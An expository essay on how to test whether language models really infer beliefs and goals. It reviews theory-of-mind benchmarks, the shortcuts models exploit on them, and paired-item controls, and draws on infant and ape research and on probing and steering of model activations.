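Researchers first tested for shortcuts with stories about false beliefs. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve such stories about as well as nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed a few details in two of Kosinski's stories.

In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. She should believe that it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that ending a probability of 99%. Ullman's changes left her with no good reason to believe it, but the model's answer hardly moved:

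| Change | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

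Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This is a good argument if nothing else explains the failure, but GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details unrelated to belief. When the transparent-bag story ended with what Sam "loves eating", the model favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported the opposite, apparently because of an accidental double space in the prompt. If an extra space can change the model's answer, its understanding of the story isn't very robust, but failing on one wording is also weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

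*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) turned Ullman's changes into a set of 183 questions. On stories like the one about the cat, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the original belief questions correctly. It got none right when the containers were transparent, or when the object was on them instead of in them. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two kinds of question.

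The newer model may have learned the usual plot so well that it applied it everywhere. Kosinski's stories all involved false beliefs, so a model could get full marks by always giving the untrue answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest another reason: models trained to be helpful may assume that every detail matters, as Grice's listeners do when they expect a remark to be relevant. Such a model might reason that the tester wouldn't mention the label if Sam couldn't read it, which is a pragmatic inference about the tester instead of Sam.

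Ullman and Shapira and colleagues assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave such stories to 757 people, who also failed half of the alterations. The researchers point out that many of the changes affect the physical scene as well as what the character knows, so someone who answers wrongly may be following the familiar plot or may have forgotten that glass is see-through. Testers should therefore try altered items on people before calling them trivial, though the human errors don't show that the models were reasoning like people.

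### What a robot's observer can see

*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) applied the same method to a task closer to goal inference. A model had to judge how a robot's behaviour would look to a person watching it. In one of the 20 situations, the robot must take a block to a place on its left or one on its right. It picks up the block and steps left, and the model is asked whether the observer can tell where the robot is going.

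GPT-4's answers to the original questions were similar to those of 100 human participants. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the observer couldn't see the robot, and offered "can't say" as an answer. GPT-4 gave the right answer in only one of the 20 situations. It seems to have based its answers on the information it had about the robot, not on what the observer knew.

The prompt may have encouraged this mistake. It told the model to imagine being the observer and then described exactly what the robot did, so the model had to ignore information it had just been given as the observer. Verma and colleagues tested people on an altered version of only one situation. Twenty people watched a video in which the robot was too blurred to make out, and 15 chose "can't say". When the robot was visible, 90% had answered correctly. People did much better than GPT-4, but a blurred video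 is a stronger reminder than a sentence, and we don't know how people would have done on the other 19 situations.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 each question ten times and took its changing answers as a sign that it lacked conviction. But the published chart shows answers generated at the most random setting available, so the changes are weak evidence about how the model reasons.

### Reasoning models

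GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new versions of Ullman's stories in case newer models had seen the originals in training. In four of the 14 questions, the character can see the object on entering the room because it is in a transparent container or on top of something. The table averages the published scores separately for these four questions and the other ten. An answer could earn half marks, for instance if the model corrected itself when asked for its reasons.

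| | Ten other questions | Four visible-object questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

Most of Ullman's changes no longer cause models much trouble. Reasoning evidently helped Claude, since the same model scored 30 points lower without it, but this comparison is based on only ten questions.

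De Haan and colleagues argue that the remaining questions are hard because the reader has to picture the room. They may also be hard because the new version omits a detail. In Ullman's version with the cat on the basket, John looks around the room when he returns. In the new version, Adu left a flower on a chest, comes back and enters the room, but there is no mention of him looking around. A reader could reasonably answer that he will look on the chest first. Adding a question such as "Can Adu see the flower from the door?" would help to show whether a model had misjudged the scene or Adu's beliefs.

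Reasoning can also replace one bias with another. De Haan and colleagues discuss results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for reworded stories about moved objects. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of those in which the character's belief was true. It apparently attributed false beliefs too often in this test. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% correct on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief questions. The models' averages, 68% for o1-preview and 59.5% for GPT-4o, hide this difference.

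Another result suggests that reasoning models work backwards from the answer options. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Hi-ToM, a set of stories with questions about what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. Removing the answer options raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1%. It also raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B from 48.1% to 62.9% when the model reasoned, but lowered it slightly when the model didn't.

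A more mundane possible explanation is the length limit. Gong and colleagues capped outputs at 2,048 tokens where they could, roughly 8,000 characters of English, and most of DeepSeek-R1's errors were in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. If the cap cut the model off, removing the options may have helped by giving it less to discuss. That would also explain why Qwen3-8B's score rose to 70.6% when the researchers ended its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

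*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) audited eight theory-of-mind datasets and found that a simple rule correctly answers 95% of the questions in Hi-ToM, and 99% of its most deeply nested ones. For a question such as "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?", the rule is to ignore Emma and Jack and answer with wherever the beans were when Nathan left.

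For the audit, Zhong and colleagues had a language model suggest possible shortcuts from a small sample of questions, then tested them on other questions. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat both random guessing and the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also looked for links between the wording of an option and whether it was correct. Four of the eight datasets failed the audit. Questions about intentions were less vulnerable to shortcuts than questions that only require tracking who saw what, which is encouraging for tests of goal inference.

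Learning such shortcuts can make a model worse on other datasets. Zhong and colleagues trained a small model on ExploreToM, one of the datasets that failed. The model's accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62% to about 95%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%.

A dataset can pass the audit and still have shortcuts. MMToM-QA passed, even though a single rule solves all its updated-belief questions. An audit of the whole set can miss a rule that works for one type of question.

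### The same request with a different walk

Shapira and colleagues recommend pairing questions and giving credit only when the model answers both correctly. For goal inference, a tester could build 100 pairs from scenes like the one with the two red keys. Both items in a pair have the same grid and the same request for "the red key", but the principal walks west in one and east in the other because they want a different gem in each. The two gems must need different keys, since otherwise a correct action wouldn't show which gem the agent thought the principal wanted.

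The table shows how some simple agents would do at naming the right one of four gems:

| Agent | Items correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the walk and always gives the same answer | at most 50% | 0% |
| Ignores the walk and tosses a coin between the two correct gems | 50% | 25% |
| Guesses among all four gems | 25% | 6.25% |
| Gets each item right with probability 0.85, independently | 85% | about 72% |

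The two items are the same problem to an agent that ignores the walk, so if it gives the same answer to both, it can get only one right. But a language model's answers can vary at random, so it might sometimes get both right by luck. Running the model at its least random setting or repeating each item reduces this risk.

The 72% is 0.85 × 0.85, but the actual pair score may differ because mistakes may cluster. An agent that gets 85% of the 200 items right makes 30 mistakes. It fails 30 pairs if each mistake falls in a different pair and 15 if the mistakes fall two to a pair, so its pair score must be between 70% and 85%. An agent that gets 60% of the items right can have a pair score anywhere from 20% to 60%. Counting pairs therefore adds the most information when the ordinary score is near the middle of the range. If o1-preview's questions had come in pairs of one true belief and one false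 belief, it could have got at most 36% of the pairs right, despite its average of 68%.

These pairs test whether the agent uses the walk, but not how, since an agent that just extends the direction of travel would get every pair right.

### The same walk with a different wall

The tester can detect that agent by keeping the principal's walk the same and moving a wall. Suppose one red door is six squares due west of the principal and another is six squares due north. Each door has a gem behind it and a red key beside it. The principal walks three squares west, then three squares north, and asks for the red key.

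In the first grid, a wall runs from the southern edge to just short of the principal's final row. It blocks the direct way west, so the shortest route to the western door goes round the wall's northern end. The principal's walk lies on such a route. If they wanted the northern door, they could have gone straight there without the three steps west.

In the second grid, the tester moves the wall so that it blocks the direct way north instead. The wall now runs from the eastern edge to just short of the principal's final column, so the shortest route to the northern door goes round its western end. The same walk is now efficient for the northern door, but its three steps north would be wasted for someone heading west.

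A rule based on direction of travel gives the same answer in both grids, because the direction is the same, so it can get at most half of the items right and can't get both items in a pair right. Choosing the nearest door doesn't help either, because both doors are six steps from where the principal stops in both grids. The only way to tell which door the principal wants is to compare the steps already taken with the steps each goal would have required.

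An agent could still pass by using another shortcut, choosing whichever door has the wall in front of it. The tester can rule this out by adding items in which the principal walks straight to the door without a wall. No finite set of items rules out every shortcut, but a rule that still gives correct answers after many such changes has to take account of walls, routes and wasted steps, so it starts to closely resemble inverse planning.

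### What infants expect

The moved-wall test comes from research on infants by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues. In their jumping-circle experiment, infants expected the circle to take a straight path once the obstacle was gone. *Sharing the World* reports that infants do this at nine months. The infants have seen what the circle approaches and have to predict how it will move, whereas the agent sees the movement and has to infer the goal. Both tasks depend on the idea that the same movement can be sensible in one layout and pointless in another.

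The infant studies also suggest controls. An infant might treat a movement as purposeful just because a barrier is nearby. An experiment in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* controls for this by keeping the barrier but making the detour much longer than necessary. The moved-wall pairs have a similar control, since both grids contain a wall and only its position differs.

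According to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants of seven to twelve months may not see an action as goal-directed if the movement is inefficient. A tester could therefore include a few walks that would be inefficient routes to any of the gems. An agent that still confidently names a gem as the goal is probably not comparing routes.

A change to the layout can also affect what an observer notices. In 2002, Gergely and two colleagues found that 14-month-olds copied an unusual action only if the adult had freely chosen it. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) made some features of the scene more or less eye-catching and got the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. They concluded that distraction might explain the earlier result better. Their study concerns imitation and doesn't undermine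 the jumping-circle experiment, but a language model might also change its answer just because the map looks different. To check for this, the tester can move a wall that isn't on any useful route and see whether the answer stays the same, as it should.

### Removing evidence and changing names

A simpler test is to delete the walk or the instruction, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did with CLIPS, and see how far the score falls. If a language model does worse without the walk, it was using the walk, but perhaps only its direction. Deleting either can also make the prompt confusing, which is a reason to prefer pairs in which both versions are complete.

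Renaming objects tests how much a model depends on familiar associations, such as those between keys and doors or wine glasses and kitchens. Kim and colleagues' version of MMToM-QA replaces the names of objects and places with letters, because some of the original scenes violated common sense. With letters, GPT-4o answered 39.8% of the goal questions correctly, and o1 answered 60.2% at medium reasoning effort. De Haan and colleagues give no scores for the same models with the original names, so we can't tell from these figures how the renaming affected performance. Even if the models scored lower with letters than with the original names, that wouldn't prove they had been using a shortcut, because letters are harder to keep track of and using knowledge about wine glasses is reasonable in a real kitchen.

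### New items and contamination

A model that has seen a test in training may recall the answer. This problem, called *contamination*, is hard to rule out because companies rarely publish their training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) considers it likely that GPT-4's training data included the published theory-of-mind tests that researchers later gave it. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. They also found that models did best on the oldest theory-of-mind datasets, though this may be partly because researchers have made newer ones harder.

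The usual remedy is to write new items. Strachan and colleagues did this for the published tests they used, changing the content but keeping the logic. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones, so it probably wasn't just reproducing memorised answers. It could still have relied on a familiar plot, since a story about a moved cat works much like one about a moved marble. A new grid is a stronger check if its layout changes which key is correct than if only the colours and coordinates are new.

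New test items don't stay new for long. Ullman chose not to publish a program for generating variations, because a model trained on enough of them might do well without learning the underlying principle. He apologised in a footnote for probably having made things harder for later researchers. Keeping some items private avoids this problem, but then other researchers can't check their quality.

Worked examples in the prompt can give away answers in the same way. All seven of Saad and colleagues' examples have two doors in front of the gem, so a tester could replace them with single-door examples and see whether the agent stops bringing a second key. If its score falls, the agent may have been copying the pattern, or the original examples may have taught it a useful habit, such as checking what lies behind the first door. The tester could check which items the agent now gets wrong to help distinguish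 these explanations.

### Simple rules and known goals

Before crediting a model with inference, a tester should also check how the simplest strategies score. On Instruction Inference, always answering "unclear" matched GPT-4o's accuracy with the walkthroughs. Shapira and colleagues found that on a test of tactless remarks, the best of their 15 models scored below a program that always gave the most common answer. Nearest-key and direction-of-travel rules are almost as easy to program, and running them shows which items they can solve. But a model may have learned an unusual rule that no one has thought to test.

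The last control is to tell the agent the goal, as Wan and colleagues did in HandMeThat, so that mistakes in reading the map don't count as mistakes about the principal. Suppose the agent brings the right key on 80% of items when it knows the goal and on 60% when it has to infer it. If a wrong inference never leads to the right key, the agent must have inferred the goal correctly on about 75% of items (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60), so the 60% score underestimates its ability to infer goals.

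That estimate assumes that planning is equally hard whether the agent is told the goal or has to infer it, which may not hold if long reasoning about the principal leaves less room for working out a route. The agent can also choose the right key after inferring the wrong gem, so the tester should ask it to name the gem as well. Telling the agent only the goal changes less than EnactToM's full-information check does, so any remaining mistakes are easier to trace to planning or map reading.

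## Internal evidence and the meaning of modelling a goal

Suppose an agent passes all these controls. It brings the right key when the tester moves a wall, ignores walls that don't matter, names the right gem, and does no better when told the goal. A sceptic can still argue that it has learned an accurate rule about walks, walls and keys without representing the principal as wanting anything.

### The logical problem

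Researchers who study apes had this argument first. In an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee watched an experimenter hide food, and a dominant chimpanzee sometimes watched too. The low-ranking animal was more likely to go for the food if the dominant one hadn't seen where it was. This looks like an understanding of what the dominant knew, but Povinelli and Vonk (2003) point out in *Chimpanzee minds* that it could also come from a rule such as "leave the food alone if the dominant was there and facing it when it was hidden."

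An animal can't observe what another knows or wants, so it must infer this from behaviour, and any behaviour that supports the inference could also prompt the animal's response directly. In a passage quoted in *Nonhuman Mindreading*, the philosopher Robert Lurz writes that "every mindreading hypothesis has ... a complementary behavior-reading hypothesis." Philosophers call this the *logical problem*. Adding another control doesn't solve it, because a sceptic can add the new cue to the behaviour-reading rule.

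For the scenes with the moved wall, the rule might score each red door by adding the steps the principal has taken to the steps they still need to reach it, then subtracting the length of the shortest route there from where they started. The agent would then fetch the key beside the door with the lowest score. The rule gives the right answer in both grids and doesn't refer to wanting anything. It is also roughly what inverse planning calculates, so the sceptic and the believer agree about the calculation and disagree only about whether its result represents a goal.

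Povinelli and Vonk suggest a different kind of test. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then meets people wearing the buckets, having never seen anyone do so before. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she can't be relying on how people with blue buckets usually behave, so she presumably understands that this person can see her. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews argues that this experiment is open to the same criticism as the earlier ones. Andrews would rather give chimpanzees a chance to look for explanations when someone behaves oddly.

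The bucket test would be even harder to run on a language model, because its training data includes many descriptions of people in blindfolds and it has no experience of wearing one.

### One variable or many rules

One reply to the logical problem appeals to simplicity. Suppose an agent has four kinds of evidence about the goal: the principal's walk, their request, the keys they already hold and the doors they have passed. It can respond in five ways, by fetching a key, unlocking a door, naming the gem, predicting the next step or asking a question. Linking each kind of evidence directly to each response takes 4 × 5 = 20 connections. If all the evidence instead feeds into one internal variable that guides every response, 4 + 5 = 9 connections are enough.

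Povinelli and Vonk don't accept this for chimpanzees. In their account, a chimpanzee can group many behaviours under one abstract category, such as "threat display", instead of relying on a long list of separate habits. A chimpanzee that reasons about minds would need these categories and also ideas about mental states. *Snipping or Editing?* describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's way of counting the steps, in which the mindreading account puts two variables between what the chimpanzee sees and what it does, while the behavioural account needs only one. Povinelli and Vonk concede that mental states would be the simpler explanation for some imaginable set of results, but they don't think the chimpanzee results are like that.

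Simplicity is a poor guide to how language models work, since a large network has room for many rules. But the argument leads to a prediction that is much easier to test in a model than in an ape. If one internal variable carries the goal, altering it should change all five responses together, whereas altering one of twenty separate rules should leave most of the agent's behaviour unchanged.

Daniel Dennett questioned whether there is anything further to find. His *intentional stance* is a strategy of treating something as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his view, a system has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters if this strategy reliably predicts what it does across a wide range of situations. On this view, the agent believes that the principal wants the western gem if that description reliably predicts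 what the agent will fetch, say and ask. A wide enough set of behavioural tests would then settle whether the agent has that belief, and the sceptic's rule would be another description of the same ability.

An agent could have memorised the answers, which is a serious worry with a short test but less of one as the range of situations grows. A table of products for every pair of ten-digit numbers would need almost 10²⁰ entries, so anything that multiplies such numbers reliably must be calculating. Twenty key-and-gem scenarios are far too few to rule out memorisation in this way.

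### Matching people's answers or their methods

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that much of the disagreement about language models arises because researchers use two standards without saying which. Under the behavioural standard, a model has theory of mind if it gives the same answers as people. Under the computational standard, it must also reach them by the same kind of process. A stricter version of the computational standard requires that process to use a theory of how mental states cause actions to infer mental states from actions, as inverse planning does.

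Hu and colleagues defend the computational standard. They compare some models to a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own head. But it passes by a method that people don't use, so its success doesn't show either that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for people.

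Few researchers defend the behavioural standard outright. Hu and colleagues find that it mostly appears as an unstated assumption in papers that credit models with theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues come close to accepting it, because they care whether a model adapts to its partner and see no practical harm in a good prediction made from the wrong variables. Dennett's view also supports it, as long as the behaviour is varied enough.

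The computational standard also has a problem, because nobody is sure what people compute. Hu and colleagues mention inverse planning, imagining what one would do oneself, and inferring mental states directly from visible features. If people often do the last of these, a model that relies on surface cues might meet the standard and still bring the wrong key.

It may be more useful to ask what a helping agent's method can do than whether people use the same method. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes *causal* theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour, from *associative* theory of mind, which only links cues to likely behaviour. An agent with causal theory of mind can work out what the principal would do if someone moved the wall. CLIPS can do this because its designers built it to, but finding out whether a language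 model can do it requires examining its internals.

### Reading and altering activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called *activations*. Researchers can record these numbers if the developer has published the model's weights, so outsiders can't do this with the strongest closed models.

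*Probing* tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. For the two red keys, it would work as follows:

1. Write several hundred scenes, half with the western gem as the goal and half with the eastern one.
2. Run the model on each scene and record the activations at one layer, just before it answers.
3. Fit a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the numbers, to predict the goal.
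4. Check the classifier on scenes that it wasn't fitted to.

A high probe score shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out. The prompt describes the principal's walk, so a probe would probably find the direction of travel in almost any model, including one whose choice of key doesn't depend on the walk.

To find out what the model uses, researchers alter its activations and see whether the answer changes. In *activation patching*, they save activations from one scene and paste them into the model while it processes another. If activations from a scene with a westward walk make the model bring the western key in a scene with an eastward walk, they contain something that affects the choice. In *steering*, researchers find a direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of scene, for example by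 subtracting one average from the other. They then add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. They should compare the result with the effect of adding a random direction of the same size, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

The information that is easiest to decode from a model may not be what drives its answer. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with Qwen3-8B, the direction with the highest decoding accuracy affected the output much less than the difference between the averages did.

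### Changing what a model says others believe

Most of this work is about beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang used stories like one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. They probed Mistral-7B's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many heads could identify what was really in the pitcher. Probes on most heads could not identify what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers identified it with more than 80% accuracy.

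The researchers then steered the most informative heads. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on questions about the character's belief. "Both" is the share of stories where the model was right in both versions.

| | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unaltered | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
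| Towards "the character believes this, and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unaltered | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Towards "the character believes this, and it is false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering Mistral towards the character's belief alone had no effect, even though a probe could read that belief. Steering it towards a belief that is also false nearly doubled the share of stories where it got both versions right. The same method raised DeepSeek's false-belief score by 27 points, but the share of stories where it got both versions right hardly changed, ending at 38%. DeepSeek was right on 63% of one version and 74% of the other, so that share could not have been lower than 37%. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to attribute false beliefs, but no better at telling when someone has one.

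The directions found with belief questions also raised Mistral's score on predicting what characters with false beliefs would do, from 30% to 40%. This is modest evidence that one internal variable affects more than one kind of answer.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Suppose the right answer is coffee, the second drink mentioned, in one story and tea, the first drink mentioned, in another. When the researchers pasted late-layer activations from the tea story into the coffee story, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they pasted activations from somewhat earlier layers, it answered "beer", the first drink mentioned in the coffee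 story. These earlier activations evidently recorded which drink to look up, not the drink itself. The researchers found a similar lookup for whether one character could see what the other was doing. They used only stories that the model already answered correctly, so the experiments show how it succeeds but not how often.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether such machinery has anything to do with minds. They compared false-belief tasks with tasks about out-of-date photographs and Python code. If someone photographs a food truck and the truck then moves, the photograph still shows the old place. A copy of a Python list likewise keeps its old values when the original changes. Largely the same attention heads affected Qwen2.5-14B's answers in all three tasks.

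Steering gave the clearest result. The researchers measured its effect in *logits*, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. A shift of one logit multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7. On the belief stories, a direction taken from other belief stories shifted the balance between the answers by 20.9 logits more than a random direction did. The corresponding figures were 23.2 for a direction taken from photographs and 15.6 for one taken from code. Belief directions transferred less well to the other tasks, with 68% of the usual effect on photographs and 36% on code.

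So these models handle false-belief stories at least partly by detecting that a record no longer matches the world. The sceptic about apes would recognise this as an internal variable that accounts for the behaviour without representing a mental state. People seem to be different, since one region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. But a general mechanism could still be part of a model of someone's mind, and Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional circuits that deal only with beliefs. They also didn't test whether these heads help a model infer what someone wants. Nothing is out of date in the red-key scene, so there is little reason to expect the heads to help there.

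### The missing experiment on goals

Nobody seems to have published the same kind of study for a principal's goal. Such a study would have to locate a model's representation of the goal it had inferred from the principal's actions and an unclear instruction, then alter that representation and test whether the model helped differently.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) is probably the closest study. It examines what people want when they share something they have made. Each message ends with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier sentence shows whether the sender is proud of the work or wants blunt criticism. In the small model Qwen2.5-3B, a probe identified the sender's wish perfectly, even with phrasings the probe hadn't seen. Yet when the sender only wanted recognition, the model held back unrequested feedback just 65% of the time. Steering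 raised this to 98%.

The steering result is less specific than it looks. Steering in opposite directions changed the number of replies with feedback by 14 out of 24, but one of the 48 random directions changed it by 13. In one of the Qwen models, steering towards recognition also cut feedback from 77% to 7% for people who had asked for it. Kwon argues from other measurements that the direction does more than turn feedback on or off, but a model that ignores an explicit request for feedback hasn't understood the sender any better.

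These senders had stated what they wanted, but in other messages the model had to infer it from a remark such as "it's a birthday present for my mom". Probes still identified what the sender wanted 87% to 95% of the time in six models, compared with 65% for a classifier that used only the words. Kwon didn't report a steering test for these messages. In a separate set, where senders implied that they wanted either sympathy or a solution, steering worked no better than steering in random directions. So there is some evidence that models represent an inferred wish, but no good evidence yet that they act on it.

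An internal representation that appears to encode a goal may encode something else. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) altered early activations in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. This made the simulated robot carry out a different task in 12 of 18 trials. But when an instruction told the robot not to do something, it did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials, and a probe for its goal gave similar readings with and without the "not". The probe apparently detected which task the instruction mentioned, regardless of whether the person wanted it done.

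In games, models do have to learn about other players from their actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that in four of five comparisons, probes recovered hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models could report them, though the probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples. Steering the models towards a different belief had only a weak effect on their moves. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that small networks trained on a cooperative cooking game learned to represent how capable their partners were. Neither study involves a person who asks for help.

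The missing experiment could start with prompts that state the goal, such as "the principal wants the eastern gem". The researcher would save activations from these prompts and paste them into scenes where the model must infer the goal and would normally choose the western gem. If the model then fetches the eastern key, names the eastern gem and predicts an eastward step, it probably uses one internal variable for both stated and inferred goals. If only its choice of key changes, the many-rules account would be better supported. The prompts should name the gem but not the key, because otherwise the pasted activations might simply encode which key to fetch.

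Even a clear success wouldn't show that the variable represents a desire. It could represent the place that makes the walk efficient, as in the account that infants understand goals without attributing mental states. The two interpretations make different predictions only if the principal is wrong about the map, for example about which door leads to the gem.

### Does the stated goal guide the action?

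Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is easier to examine than activations. But a sentence like "the principal wants the western gem" does not prove that the agent inferred this and then used it to choose an action. In the earlier tests, GPT-4 once brought the right keys while naming the wrong gem, and DeepSeek-R1 named more goals correctly when given worked examples but did not choose better actions.

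The choice may also come before the sentence that seems to explain it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Typically, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model eventually stated a choice in its reasoning, and in all but one of these its preference had settled earlier, usually by hundreds of tokens.

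The written reasoning evidently still influences the choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its move tended to follow the new text. The alterations they tried on its activations had much less effect. However, a sentence near the end of the reasoning may only report a choice that earlier text had already determined. The model in this experiment was also pursuing its own goal and had no one else's to infer.

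A similar experiment could test whether an agent uses the goal it attributes to a principal:

1. Let the agent reason about a scene until it names the gem it thinks the principal wants, and stop it there.
2. Change the name of the gem and leave everything else as it was.
3. Let the agent continue, and record which key it brings.
4. Repeat this with a sentence that is reworded but names the same gem.

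Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent switches to the key for the new gem in 70 of 100 scenes when the stated goal changes, and in 5 of 100 when only the wording changes. The stated goal then makes a difference of 65 percentage points. In related work, Ruan and colleagues gave models descriptions of other users' beliefs, but those descriptions came from outside the model's own reasoning.

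An agent that doesn't switch may still be using the goal. It may notice that the principal is walking west, decide that the altered sentence is a mistake and correct it, as a good helper should. The experimenter can avoid this problem by using scenes where both gems are about equally likely, so that neither sentence conflicts with the evidence. Changing the sentence at different points in the reasoning would also help show whether the agent had already settled on a key.

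If the agent switches, it can act on a written goal, as it could if someone had told it the goal. It may still have picked that goal by extending the direction of the walk, so the experimenter also needs the moved-wall pairs. An agent that passes both checks has inferred a goal from what the principal did and used it to choose how to help.
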